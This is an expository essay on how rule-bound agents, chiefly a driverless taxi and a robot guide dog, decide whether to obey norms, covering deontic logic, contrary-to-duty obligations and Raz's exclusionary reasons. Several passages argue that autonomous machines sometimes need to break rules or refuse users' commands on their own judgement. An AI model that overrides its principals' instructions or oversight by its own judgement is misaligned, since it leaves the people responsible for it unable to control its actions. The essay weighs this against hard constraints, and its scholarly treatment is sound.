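# How an agent weighs obligations against other reasons to decide whether to obey

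## Norms, obligations and reasons

An agent subject to rules, whether a person, a working animal or a computer program, will sometimes find that a rule conflicts with its other reasons for acting, and must then decide whether to obey. Moral and legal philosophers have long argued about how it should decide, mainly through the theory of reasons for action. Logicians study the problem through deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Engineers now face it too, because programs drive taxis through city traffic and trade for people in online markets, under rules that someone else wrote with other circumstances in mind. Computer scientists study it in a field called normative multi-agent systems. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines such a system as one where several agents interact under explicit norms and can decide whether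 to follow them.

### The basic terms

A norm is a general rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. A 50 km/h speed limit is a norm, and so is the rule that a guide dog obeys its handler. An obligation is what a norm requires of a particular agent once the norm's conditions hold. A taxi standing in its depot has no obligation under the speed limit in the town centre. When it enters the 50 km/h zone, an obligation to keep to the limit follows from the norm and the facts. Logicians call this step detachment.

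To violate a norm is to act contrary to what it requires. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the word disobedience for violations that the agent intends. A taxi with an out-of-date map, which has no record that the limit has dropped, violates the norm without disobeying it. (They go on to divide disobedience into four types, according to the arguments an agent can offer and its attitude to publicity and punishment.)

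A sanction is what an institution, the body that monitors and enforces the norms, imposes for a violation. It may be a fine, a ban from a website or a claim against the manufacturer. It adds a motive for compliance. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that agents will ignore a norm if the sanction is too weak, and that a sanction that is far too strong, such as execution for walking on the grass, disrupts the society that the norm was meant to help. The obligation is separate from the sanction, so a taxi that speeds where there is no camera or police officer has still violated the limit.

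A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the case of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would get more rest at home. The promise is a reason to go and the extra rest is a reason to stay, but she cannot do both. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her need for rest. A reason's weight is how much it matters to what she should do, and it need not be a number. Other facts matter without having weight themselves. If someone had forced Sarah to make the promise, that fact might not be a reason to do anything, but it could stop the promise from being a reason at all.

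Rules have a similar split between exceptions and justified violations, and much of the argument about disobedience depends on it. An exception is a condition under which a norm yields no obligation. If the traffic code exempts ambulances from the speed limit, an ambulance at 80 km/h breaks no rule. In a justified violation, the obligation stands and the agent breaches it for sufficient reason. The two are easy to confuse. Slavkovik and colleagues label a taxi that speeds for a dying passenger a "norm exception", but in their scheme the institution records a breach and then waives the fine, which treats the case as a justified violation.

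### Constraints and norms

A designer who wants taxis to keep to 50 km/h could fit each one with a limiter that stops it from going faster. A constraint like this makes the forbidden action impossible, whereas a driver can still break a norm, such as a speed limit with a fine attached. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with bringing this distinction into the study of multi-agent systems, under the names regimentation (the agent cannot violate the rule) and regulation (the agent can violate it but chooses not to). They remark that a rule nobody could break would look more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

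One argument for norms is that constraints cannot prevent every violation. A bank's software can ensure that an account never goes below zero, since the balance exists inside the software, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, an online marketplace cannot physically force a seller to send the goods. According to Noriega and colleagues, designers can regiment what lies inside the system but can only regulate what lies outside it.

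A more general argument is that designers usually cannot foresee every situation. To replace the speed limit with constraints that always give the right result, the designer would have to list every exception in advance: the limit is 50 km/h unless a passenger is having a heart attack, but it still applies if the road is icy or an ambulance is closer than the hospital, and so on. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that such a list is possible only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, conditions change, agents interact in ways that nobody planned, and people disagree about what they want. An agent that could never break a rule would therefore sometimes act badly in situations its designer had not foreseen.

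Instead of listing exceptions, the designer could write an open-ended clause, such as "50 km/h, unless more speed is necessary to save a life", so that the taxi would not break the rule by speeding in such an emergency. The car would still have to judge whether a life is in danger, whether speed would help and what risk it puts on other people, and these judgements are no easier for being part of the rule. The argument from foresight therefore shows that an agent in an open environment needs judgement somewhere, but not that any given agent has good judgement. A designer who doubts an agent's judgement has a respectable reason to fit the limiter.

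Norms also make it easier to design a system that can handle violations. A specification that rules out illegal behaviour doesn't say what should happen if it occurs anyway. Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints for this reason, and add that permissions are awkward to express as constraints at all. Disobedience can also show that a rule needs changing. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a platform that bans images of female nipples, and activists who post them anyway because the ban also covers videos on self-examination for breast cancer. A filter that made these posts impossible would hide the evidence that the rule needs changing. They warn that regimentation, which makes violations impossible, is always tempting online, where it is easy to implement, and that it can deprive people of basic rights.

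Constraints still have advantages over norms that an agent can violate. Nobody has to watch for violations or decide how to respond to them, and a constraint acts before any harm is done, whereas a fine comes after. Mirsky writes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) that existing autonomous systems rely on hard constraints for safety, and that it is harder to design an agent that disobeys intelligently and stays safe. Many systems use both constraints and violable norms. The mix should depend on how well the designer can foresee the cases and how much damage a single wrong violation would do.

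### A taxi and a guide dog

Slavkovik and colleagues describe two cases in which a driverless taxi speeds. In the first, the taxi is in a 50 km/h zone and speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. Speeding carries a fine, but the taxi has good cause and the authorities are expected to void it. In the second, the road is empty and dry and visibility is good, so the danger is small, but the taxi's only reason for speeding is to save time.

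The emergency is realistic, since robotaxi passengers have had medical emergencies and at least two have given birth on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). But a remote assistant may be able to call an ambulance, so the emergency is a reason to drive on only if driving on gets the passenger help sooner than stopping and waiting.

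The other case comes from guide-dog work, which is about a century old. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, describes how a blind handler at a kerb listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for what the handler may miss, such as a car turning on red or running the light, and refuses to cross until it is safe. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. In a robot version used by Slavkovik and colleagues, the light is green for the pedestrian and the user commands the robot forward, but it moves the other way because a car is coming through on red.

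A command is not itself a norm. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, note that norms rest on values or reasons and are backed by some mechanism for monitoring and sanctions, while a user need not justify a request and has few sanctions available. The dog's refusal counts as disobedience because a standing norm tells it to obey its handler, and the command "forward" turns that norm into an obligation to move. Refusing a command can also be a way of obeying a norm, as when a taxi rejects a passenger's order to make an illegal U-turn.

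Slavkovik and colleagues apply a test from the philosopher Gert, under which a violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They classify the emergency taxi and the guide dog as strongly justifiable and the time-saving taxi as unjustifiable. The two justifiable cases differ in whom the broken rule protects. The dog breaks a rule meant to benefit its handler in order to protect that handler, so the violation serves the rule's purpose. The taxi puts its passenger's life ahead of a rule that protects everyone else on the road, and those people have had no say. A method that handles the guide dog case well may therefore fail on the emergency taxi.

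### Three questions about one act

Suppose a taxi has sped through the town centre. We can ask whether it ought to have done so, what moved it to do so, and what other people may hold it to. The answer to one of these questions may not settle the others.

What an agent ought to do, all things considered, depends on how the reasons for and against the action compare, but philosophers disagree about which facts count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses the philosopher Judith Thomson's example in which flipping your light switch will, by a freak coincidence, cause a flash that badly burns your neighbour. You ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but you may given what you know. Some philosophers hold that only facts the agent is in a position to know bear on what it ought to do, and others accept two kinds of "ought".

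Robotaxis make this problem common. In the first nine months that the robotaxi company Waymo operated in Austin, the city's emergency services logged 99 calls about "sleepers", passengers who had nodded off. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times, but dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack when the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. If a taxi sped whenever a passenger was unresponsive, it might have a good reason each time based on its evidence, even though the facts would usually not justify speeding. A program can act only on the evidence it has, while someone who checks its record afterwards will often know the facts, so judging a choice by the evidence will sometimes give a different result from judging it by the facts.

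The reasons that favour an action can differ from the reasons that move an agent to do it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She would then be doing what good reasons support, but not for those reasons. For a machine, the equivalent of a motive is whichever consideration determined the choice in its program. If the taxi that speeds to save time is carrying a passenger with a heart attack, it does the right thing by luck. It would also speed with a healthy passenger, so a single good outcome is weak evidence of good judgement.

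The agent chooses before the event, while the institution observing it classifies its behaviour afterwards, from logs, sensors and whatever account the agent gives. The agent may offer a justification, arguing that the violation was right and should carry no sanction, or an excuse, arguing that it could not help the violation or did not know of it. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, look to case law for limits on what an observer may demand. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, two railway employees helped a man onto a moving train, his package fell and exploded, and a scale on the platform toppled onto Mrs Palsgraf. New York's highest court found no negligence, because the employees could not have foreseen the harm. Singh and Singh infer that an agent has no obligation to depart from a norm when it could not have predicted that following the norm would end badly.

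They also insist that the legitimacy of a violation should determine the sanction, never the reverse. An agent may still consider a possible fine, and Slavkovik and colleagues include expected sanctions among its reasons. A low chance of a fine reduces the expected cost of speeding for the time-saving taxi, but it doesn't help the taxi decide whether speeding is right. The machine also need not be the one that pays. Noriega and colleagues regard most software agents as representatives of people, and compare them to an accountant who prepares a filing for a business owner, who is usually the one responsible for it.

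### From compliance to deliberation

Early research assumed that agents would comply. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked what traffic laws would keep mobile robots from colliding on a grid if every programmer obeyed the laws and could assume that the others did too. Their simplest law sends every robot along one snaking path through the whole grid. This prevents all collisions, but a robot may have to travel the entire path to reach a neighbouring square. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when different people design the agents, some of them may find a law irrational to follow. By 2006 Boella and colleagues included the freedom to decide about norms in their definition of the field. In 2012 Dastani, Logan and colleagues described "norm-aware" agents, which weigh their goals, the norms and the sanctions before choosing a plan, and which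 can violate a norm and accept the penalty. In 2023 Singh and Singh shifted attention from whether a violation benefits the agent to whether it is legitimate. Mirsky still complained in 2025 that most cooperative AI systems were rigidly obedient. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a human and a follower that has more information about hazards. In the model the follower prevents harm even when no safe path to the goal exists, but this result assumes that the surroundings do not change, which is a large assumption at a street crossing.

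An agent that decides for itself whether to obey must settle several questions in order. The emergency taxi must first establish that the speed limit applies to it here and that no exception removes the obligation. It must then decide whether to treat the obligation as one more reason to weigh or as what philosophers call an exclusionary reason, which bars the agent from acting on certain other reasons, however strong they are. Next it compares the obligation with the reasons for speeding. If it decides to speed, it must also plan how, since some ways of speeding are better than others, and slowing down at junctions may be part of a better one. Afterwards it must explain its decision to whoever issues the fine. Before allowing such a car on the road, people will want to test whether it speeds when, and only when, it should.

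## Working out which obligations apply

Before the taxi can decide whether to obey the speed limit, it has to work out from the traffic code which obligations it has now. This step, called detachment, is simple when a single norm applies to a single fact. It is much harder when the agent has already broken a norm or when two norms conflict, and a disobedient agent will often face both situations.

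### Factual and deontic detachment

Logicians write O(A) for "A is obligatory" and O(B | A) for "B is obligatory given A". Kjos-Hanssen (1996), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, gives the two standard schemas for detaching an obligation:

- Factual detachment: from O(B | A) and A, infer O(B).
- Deontic detachment: from O(B | A) and O(A), infer O(B).

The taxi uses factual detachment when it enters the 50 km/h zone. Deontic detachment starts from what ought to be the case, whether or not it is. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) illustrates this with the logician David Makinson's example of a publisher's instructions to authors. If the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the main text must be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point. An author with that text area can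 conclude that the references must be in 10-point before typesetting any text.

Deontic detachment also goes wrong when the norms bind different people. Suppose John ought to pay Peter the $1,000 he owes him, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. This inference implies that Peter ought to write the receipt now, even though John has paid nothing. Makinson attributes the error to the passage of time and the change of person, and allows such chaining only when one agent is responsible throughout. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that agents may assume their own compliance but not other people's. For example, drivers ought to stop at a red light, and if they stop, a robot guide dog ought to lead its handler across the road. A dog that chained these norms would lead its handler across even when a car was running the light.

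Philosophers disagree even about what an agent should assume about its own future actions. Pigozzi and van der Torre retell the story of Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, but if he accepts he will keep putting it off, which is the worst outcome. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he can accept and then write. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he won't write. Suppose a taxi could speed safely by slowing down at junctions, but tests show that it doesn't slow down. It is in the professor's position, and its designer has good reason to side with the actualists.

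### What to do once a norm is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when an agent has broken another. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used four sentences to show how much trouble these obligations cause:

1. A certain man ought to go to the help of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
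4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, none of them follows from the rest, and the obvious conclusion is that he ought not to tell them.

Standard deontic logic, which goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, cannot reproduce this. In it, O(A) means that A is true in every ideal world, roughly a possible situation in which everything is as it ought to be. Under its axiom K, O(A → B) and O(A) together imply O(B). Under its axiom D, O(A) and O(¬A) are never both true. Let g stand for going and t for telling. Chisholm's sentences become O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. By K, the duty to go and the duty to tell if he goes imply O(t). The fact that he stays at home, together with the norm for that case, implies O(¬t). By D, these two results contradict each other, even though Chisholm's four sentences are consistent.

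Rewriting either conditional duty doesn't help, because it makes one of the four sentences redundant, as Kjos-Hanssen points out. If the duty to tell becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fact that he stays at home, because in this logic any conditional with a false "if" clause is true. By the same rule, it is true that if he goes, he ought to burn their house down. If the duty not to tell becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g), since he goes in every ideal world.

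In the puzzle, the two kinds of detachment lead to conflicting obligations. Suppose the taxi ought to keep to 50 km/h, and that it ought to leave its hazard lights off if it does and switch them on if it doesn't. If it drives at 80 km/h, then by deontic detachment it ought to leave the lights off, but by factual detachment it ought to switch them on.

One response is to rank worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into ideal and not ideal. O(B | A) then means that B is true in the best of the worlds where A is true. Worlds where the man goes and tells rank highest, and worlds where he stays at home without telling rank above those where he stays at home after announcing a visit. The three norms are now consistent, but Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that the ranking makes little use of the fourth sentence. It does not let us infer from "he is not going" that he has an unconditional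 duty not to tell.

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones supplied a licence in 1996 by asking what the agent can still change. In their system, factual detachment works only when the condition is a fixed fact and the agent could still either meet or breach the resulting obligation. If nothing can now get the man to his neighbours, his actual duty is to keep quiet, while his ideal duty to go remains and he has violated it. (Kjos-Hanssen found a counter-example in which one of their technical conditions clashes with the others.)

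Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, reach a similar result by setting arguments against one another. In their example, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog, and this cannot be changed. That fixed fact defeats the argument that there ought to be no dog, and also the argument that there ought to be no sign, which depends on it. The argument that there ought to be a sign survives. Following Carmo and Jones, they count a fact as fixed if it is in the past, causally impossible to change, or practically impossible to change, as when a stubborn owner refuses to give up the dog and nobody dares to argue with her.

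An agent working out its own obligations shouldn't treat choices it can still change as fixed facts. The stubborn owner's neighbours can treat her refusal to give up the dog as fixed, but she shouldn't, because she could give it up tomorrow. Likewise, a taxi driving at 80 km/h can brake. If it treated its speeding as fixed, it would ignore the duty to slow down and consider only the duty to switch on the hazard lights. It can still drop its intention to keep speeding, even though it can't undo the kilometre it has already driven at 80.

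### Norms as pairs

Standard deontic logic has a deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised in 1938. "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise in an ordinary logical argument. What can be true is that, under a given set of norms, John ought to leave. Makinson and van der Torre built input/output logic on this distinction in 2000. A norm in their system is a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires, and the pair has no truth value. The agent feeds in the facts and gets out a list of requirements. In the simplest version it

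1. draws every logical consequence of the facts,
2. collects the requirement x of every norm whose condition a is among those consequences, and
3. adds whatever follows logically from these requirements.

Other versions allow more inferences. Suppose one norm requires a taxi to call its remote assistant if the passenger is asleep, and another requires the same call if the passenger is ill. A taxi that knows only that its passenger is asleep or ill has established neither condition, so in the simplest version it has no duty to call. A version with reasoning by cases sensibly concludes that it must call. A further version treats the requirements it derives as facts when deriving more requirements, which amounts to deontic detachment. Because this is a separate version, a designer can allow deontic detachment for a publisher's style sheet and leave it out for road traffic.

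To deal with broken norms, the agent looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. In Chisholm's case, the norms are (always, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), and the fact is ¬g. The agent drops (always, g), the norm that requires going, because its requirement contradicts the fact. The other two norms remain and yield ¬t, the duty not to tell.

This gives the right advice, but because the broken norm has been removed, the output doesn't show that he broke it. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, insist that a driver who is going too fast is still obliged to keep to the limit, and they expect any logic of norms to keep an obligation in force even when it is violated. A designer can meet this requirement by running the calculation twice. The simplest version, without the consistency check,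 yields both g and ¬t, and comparing these with the facts shows that the man has failed to go. The version with the check then shows what he should do about it.

### Two obligations that conflict

Suppose the traffic code requires the emergency taxi to stay at or below 50 km/h, and its operator's duty of care to passengers requires it to go faster. Let A stand for exceeding 50 km/h. Then both O(A) and O(¬A) hold. Axiom D rules this out, but dropping D makes matters worse. Let B be anything, such as driving into the river.

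1. A → (¬A → B) is a truth of logic, because a contradiction entails everything.
2. Truths of logic hold in every ideal world, so O(A → (¬A → B)).
3. By K and O(A), we get O(¬A → B).
4. By K and O(¬A), we get O(B).

The taxi's two conflicting obligations imply that it ought to drive into the river, and by the same steps that it ought not to. Logicians call this explosion. Some philosophers reply that genuine obligations never conflict, so one of the two will turn out not to be an obligation. They may be right about the final verdict, but an agent has to collect its obligations before it can reach that verdict.

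The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested combining two obligations only when the agent could meet both. Nair shows in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* that this restriction isn't enough. Nair begins with two everyday inferences. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his religion requires him not to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. And if drivers ought to go slower than 50 miles per hour, they ought to go slower than 100. Both inferences are plainly good. But if a taxi ought to exceed 50 and also ought not to, then by the speeding inference it ought to exceed 50 or drive into the river, because exceeding 50 entails doing one or the other. The taxi could meet this obligation while staying at or below 50, so van Fraassen's restriction allows the two to be combined, and by Smith's inference the taxi ought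 to drive into the river.

Nair then proves that no deontic logic, in the strict sense of a theory of what follows deductively, can keep the two good inferences and block the bad one. Deductive consequence is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. It also satisfies "cut", meaning that anything already derived can serve as a premise in the next step. Given both properties, the explosion follows from the everyday inferences. Good reasoning about obligations must therefore lack at least one of them, so it isn't simply deduction.

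His own account starts from an idea popular in ethics, that reasons explain obligations, so it matters where an obligation comes from. Smith's obligation to fight or serve comes from the law, independently of his religion. The taxi's supposed obligation to exceed 50 or drive into the river comes entirely from the reason for exceeding 50. Giordani's *Reason-based Deontic Logic* builds a formal system on a similar distinction. An agent may combine compatible basic reasons and draw consequences from the result, but may not combine those consequences with further reasons as if they were independent. This rule allows Smith's inference and blocks the conclusion that the taxi should drive into the river.

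The main alternative is to stop deriving a reason for "A or B" from a reason for A whenever there is also a reason against A. Giordani thinks this rules out too much. Someone who has promised to dine with two friends on the same evening has a reason to turn up to at least one of the dinners, but under the alternative we can't draw that conclusion.

Input/output logic with the consistency check also avoids the explosion and gives up monotonicity. The emergency taxi has two largest consistent sets of norms, one containing the speed limit and the other containing the duty of care. A "bold" reasoner accepts whatever either set yields, so it has two obligations and cannot meet both. A "sceptical" reasoner accepts only what both sets yield, so it has no obligation about its speed. Neither reasoner concludes that it must drive into the river, but they still can't determine how fast to drive.

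### Exceptions and justified violations

Programs easily confuse exceptions, which remove an obligation, with violations, which breach it. Parent and van der Torre discuss a set of holiday-cottage regulations, devised by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, under which there must be no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage with a dog must have a white fence. An owner with a dog and a white fence has broken no rule, but an owner with a white fence and no dog has broken the ban, even though the fence is the required colour. The norms about existing fences and dogs both conflict with the ban and have narrower conditions than it does. A program that always lets the narrower norm override the broader one would therefore treat both as exceptions, and the ban would no longer apply once someone had built a fence.

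Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, distinguish the cases by attaching conditions and constraints to each norm. A norm applies if its conditions follow from what the agent has established and none of its constraints do. The ban on fences has the presence of a dog as a constraint, so it doesn't apply if the agent has established that there is a dog. It has no constraint about the fence, so building one doesn't cancel the ban. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it. Each duty has a valid proof, but no valid proof combines them into one demand.

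The same method works for facts that the agent only presumes. If Mary is an adult, the agent may presume that she has a job and conclude that she ought to file an income-tax form. When it learns that she is a university student, it withdraws both the presumption and the conclusion. Taxis need to reason this way because they presume most of what they believe about their passengers.

The method does not write in the exceptions or choose between conflicting obligations. To write in the exceptions, someone must compare the norms in pairs and add the condition of each more specific norm to the more general one, which brings back much of the work of listing exceptions in advance. Conflicts can remain because, as Piazza and Sabatini prove, their system yields an obligation exactly when at least one maximal consistent way of applying the norms contains it. They defend this bold policy by arguing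 that a sceptical one would throw out too many viable obligations. But the emergency taxi would get one proof that it must keep to 50 and another that it must not, and would need something more, such as the priorities in John Horty's default logic, to choose between them.

Whether the taxi's speeding falls under an exception or is a justified violation can affect what the taxi must do afterwards. Suppose the code reads "50 km/h, unless the vehicle is carrying someone in a medical emergency". A taxi driving at 80 km/h with a heart-attack patient on board then has no obligation to keep to 50. It may have to show that the emergency was real, but it has not breached the code. If the code has no such clause, the taxi breaches its obligation, however good its reason. The breach also triggers any norms conditional on it, which might require the taxi to switch on its hazard lights, report the incident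 and compensate a cyclist it forced off the road. (Whether the authorities waive the fine is a separate matter.) A designer who writes every good reason for speeding into the rule as an exception also removes the breach on which the cyclist's claim might depend.

This fits the philosopher W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties, which bind us unless a weightier duty overrides them. Ross held that even when we are right to break a promise, we still recognise a duty to keep it. Parent and van der Torre give an example in which an overridden duty applies in full again. Someone should not take a child's unattended bicycle, but if a neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, they should take it and ride for help. If they don't go for help, they still may not take the bicycle. Similarly, a taxi carrying a patient may speed only towards treatment.

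An agent also cannot always rely on a conflict that it created. Parent and van der Torre describe a woman who has promised to go to a party but doesn't want to stay. She leaves her coffee machine on so that the risk of a fire will give her a duty to go home. Preventing the fire may well then outweigh the promise, but she already did wrong by leaving the machine on.

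## Deciding whether an obligation outweighs other reasons or excludes them

If the traffic code has no clause for medical emergencies, the agent driving the taxi with a heart-attack patient still has to decide whether to weigh the obligation to keep to 50 km/h against all the reasons for speeding, or to treat the obligation as ruling some of those reasons out of consideration.

Many philosophers favour weighing obligations against other reasons. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter, 2024) defends the view that an agent ought to do something if and only if its reasons for doing it outweigh its reasons for any alternative. The main rival view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975).

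Obligations are often not very weighty, which is one reason to look beyond weight. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise creates an obligation, but an elderly relative's urgent need for help may defeat it, even if nobody is obliged to help the relative. If an obligation can be weaker than an ordinary reason, something other than strength must make it special. Raz proposes that an obligation changes which other reasons the agent may act on.

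### Raz's account

A first-order reason counts for or against an action. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason, and Raz calls the negative kind exclusionary. In his best-known example, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. He must choose between a private school and a state school. If he pays for the private school, he cannot quit his job to write a book. He is also prominent locally, so other parents may copy his choice, including some who can barely afford the fees.

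Raz gives no weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose, ignoring the other parents, that the boy's interests count 6 for the private school and 3 for the state school, and the book counts 5 for the state school. If all these reasons are weighed together, the state school wins by 8 to 6. But the promise excludes the book, so the private school wins by 6 to 3.

The promise does not outweigh Colin's reason for writing the book, because it is not a reason for choosing either school. Nor does it cancel that reason, in the way that coercion could stop Sarah's promise to her mother from being a reason. Whiting, in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, explains the difference by asking what an agent could sensibly regret. If a friend releases you from a promise to meet at the pub and you go to the cinema instead, you have no broken promise to regret. But Colin could reasonably regret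 not writing the book, because his reason for writing it is as strong as ever.

Raz thinks that rules and an authority's orders exclude reasons, as Colin's promise does, but also favour a particular action. He calls this combination a protected reason. So a speed limit gives the taxi a reason to stay at or below 50 and bars it from acting on certain reasons to speed. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, describes a judge who must impose a minimum sentence on a defendant whose circumstances call for leniency. The judge does not weigh those circumstances against the sentencing rule, but still regrets the sentence.

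Exclusion restricts which reasons an agent acts on but leaves it free to think about anything. Raz sees no harm in someone working through the excluded arguments for amusement, provided they don't trust the result enough to act on it. Similarly, a self-driving taxi may calculate how many minutes speeding would save and log the figure, as long as this doesn't affect how fast it drives.

### When an authority deserves obedience

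It would be dangerous if anybody could exclude an agent's reasons just by issuing an order. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another", and this raises the question of why anyone should let that happen. Raz answers with the normal justification thesis. It says that the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz also holds that A should base the directives on those same reasons. He called the whole account the service conception of authority, and in *The Problem of Authority* he acknowledges that many readers found it implausible and that it may seem too thin.

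An example shows why the thesis leads to exclusion. Suppose the council's speed limits are right on 95 of 100 stretches of road, and the taxi's own judgement is right on 85. A taxi that follows the limit except where it disagrees is in effect following its own judgement everywhere, so it is right on only 85. To benefit from the council's better record, it has to follow the limit even where it disagrees. It would do better still if it could pick out the five stretches where the council is wrong, but then it would be the better judge of those stretches, and the council would have no authority over it there.

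Under the thesis, someone can therefore have authority over one matter and not another. A blind handler knows where they want to go, while the guide dog is better able to see a car running the light. So the handler has authority over the route but not over whether the road is clear. A robot guide dog could accept "forward" as settling the direction and still refuse to move if a car is coming.

An agent's own condition can also be a reason not to trust its judgement. Raz describes Ann, who is offered a complicated investment late at night after an exhausting day and must decide by midnight. She declines without trying to assess the offer. Adams points out that her tiredness has nothing to do with whether the investment is good, and that it would give her no reason to decline if an alert partner could assess the offer for her. A self-driving taxi with a dirty camera has a similar problem when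 it estimates the risk of speeding, and it may be able to pass the question to a remote assistant.

Raz limits his thesis to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, so a matchmaker with an excellent record doesn't acquire authority over whom you marry. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that the thesis still grants authority too easily, because a person may have no standing to demand obedience even if following their instructions would give better results. Ignoring an expert's instructions about your own savings may be foolish, but it is hardly disobedience. The objection matters less for the speed limit, since other road users have a claim on how the taxi is driven.

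Even a legitimate authority need not exclude every reason against obeying it. Arbitration illustrates which reasons it might exclude. Two parties go to an arbitrator because their own judgements conflict. The arrangement would be pointless if each accepted the ruling only when they agreed with it, so their views on the merits of the case are excluded. But Adams notes that a ruling excludes those views only within the limits in which arbitration itself makes sense. If one party finds out that the other bribed the arbitrator, the bribe is still a good reason to reject the ruling, because it is not a view on the merits.

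The law is a harder case because it is less clear which reasons a legal norm excludes. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, admires Raz's account of legal norms as protected reasons but has doubts about parts of it. On the widest reading, a legal norm excludes all reasons against doing what it prescribes, so a citizen would never have a usable reason to disobey a valid one. To leave room for justified violations, the account must specify which reasons a norm does not exclude. A speed limit might plausibly exclude a driver's hurry and the driver's own opinion of the road, but it is much less plausible that it excludes a passenger's heart attack, which the council probably did not consider when it set the limit.

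### The case for weighing everything

Anyone who has made a difficult choice is familiar with weighing reasons. Kiesewetter sees this familiarity as an advantage of the balancing view, which explains what we ought to do in terms of such weighing. The view can also account for most of what makes rules valuable without excluding any reasons.

Ordinary reasons can be enough to coordinate drivers. Once everyone in a country drives on the left, anyone who drives on the right will probably hit someone, so drivers have reason to stay on the left even if there were good reasons to choose the right originally. An agent can also weigh expertise as evidence. The council has accident records that the taxi lacks, so a limit of 50 on a road that looks safe at 65 suggests a hidden danger, and the taxi should raise its estimate of the risk. Other people also plan around the limit. A pedestrian judging a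 gap in the traffic assumes that cars are doing about 50, which is a reason not to go faster whenever a pedestrian may be about.

A weighing agent can also respond when these benefits disappear. If the taxi knows that the council lowered the limit to protect children near a school, and the school has closed for good, the limit is no longer evidence of danger to children. An agent that excludes its own view of the road would keep obeying. This favours weighing if the taxi knows why the limit is there, but agents can easily be wrong about a rule's purpose. The council may also have lowered the limit because of a blind bend.

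Some critics doubt that exclusion adds anything to weight. Mian (2002), in *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that examples of exclusion in a strong sense are very hard to find, and that exclusion in any weaker sense looks the same as weight. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues similarly that outweighing and disabling can explain most of what exclusion is meant to explain, and that they fit better with our judgements of praise and blame.

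The balancing view has the most trouble with rules whose benefits depend on agents not weighing their reasons case by case. A party that loses an arbitration can count the survival of arbitration as a reason to accept the ruling, but one refusal does the practice very little damage, and the party's grievance may be large. If every losing party weighed these reasons separately, many would refuse and few people would use arbitrators.

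### Acting against the balance of reasons

The most common complaint about exclusion is that it sometimes requires an agent to do what they have less reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised to consider only their daughter's good when spending a bonus. The daughter is already very happy and nothing the parent buys will make much difference to her, but the parent would greatly enjoy an espresso machine, or could give the money to an effective charity. The promise may still require the parent to spend the money on her. Raz presents this kind of result as a feature of his account, while others, including the philosopher Ruth Chang, consider it a fault.

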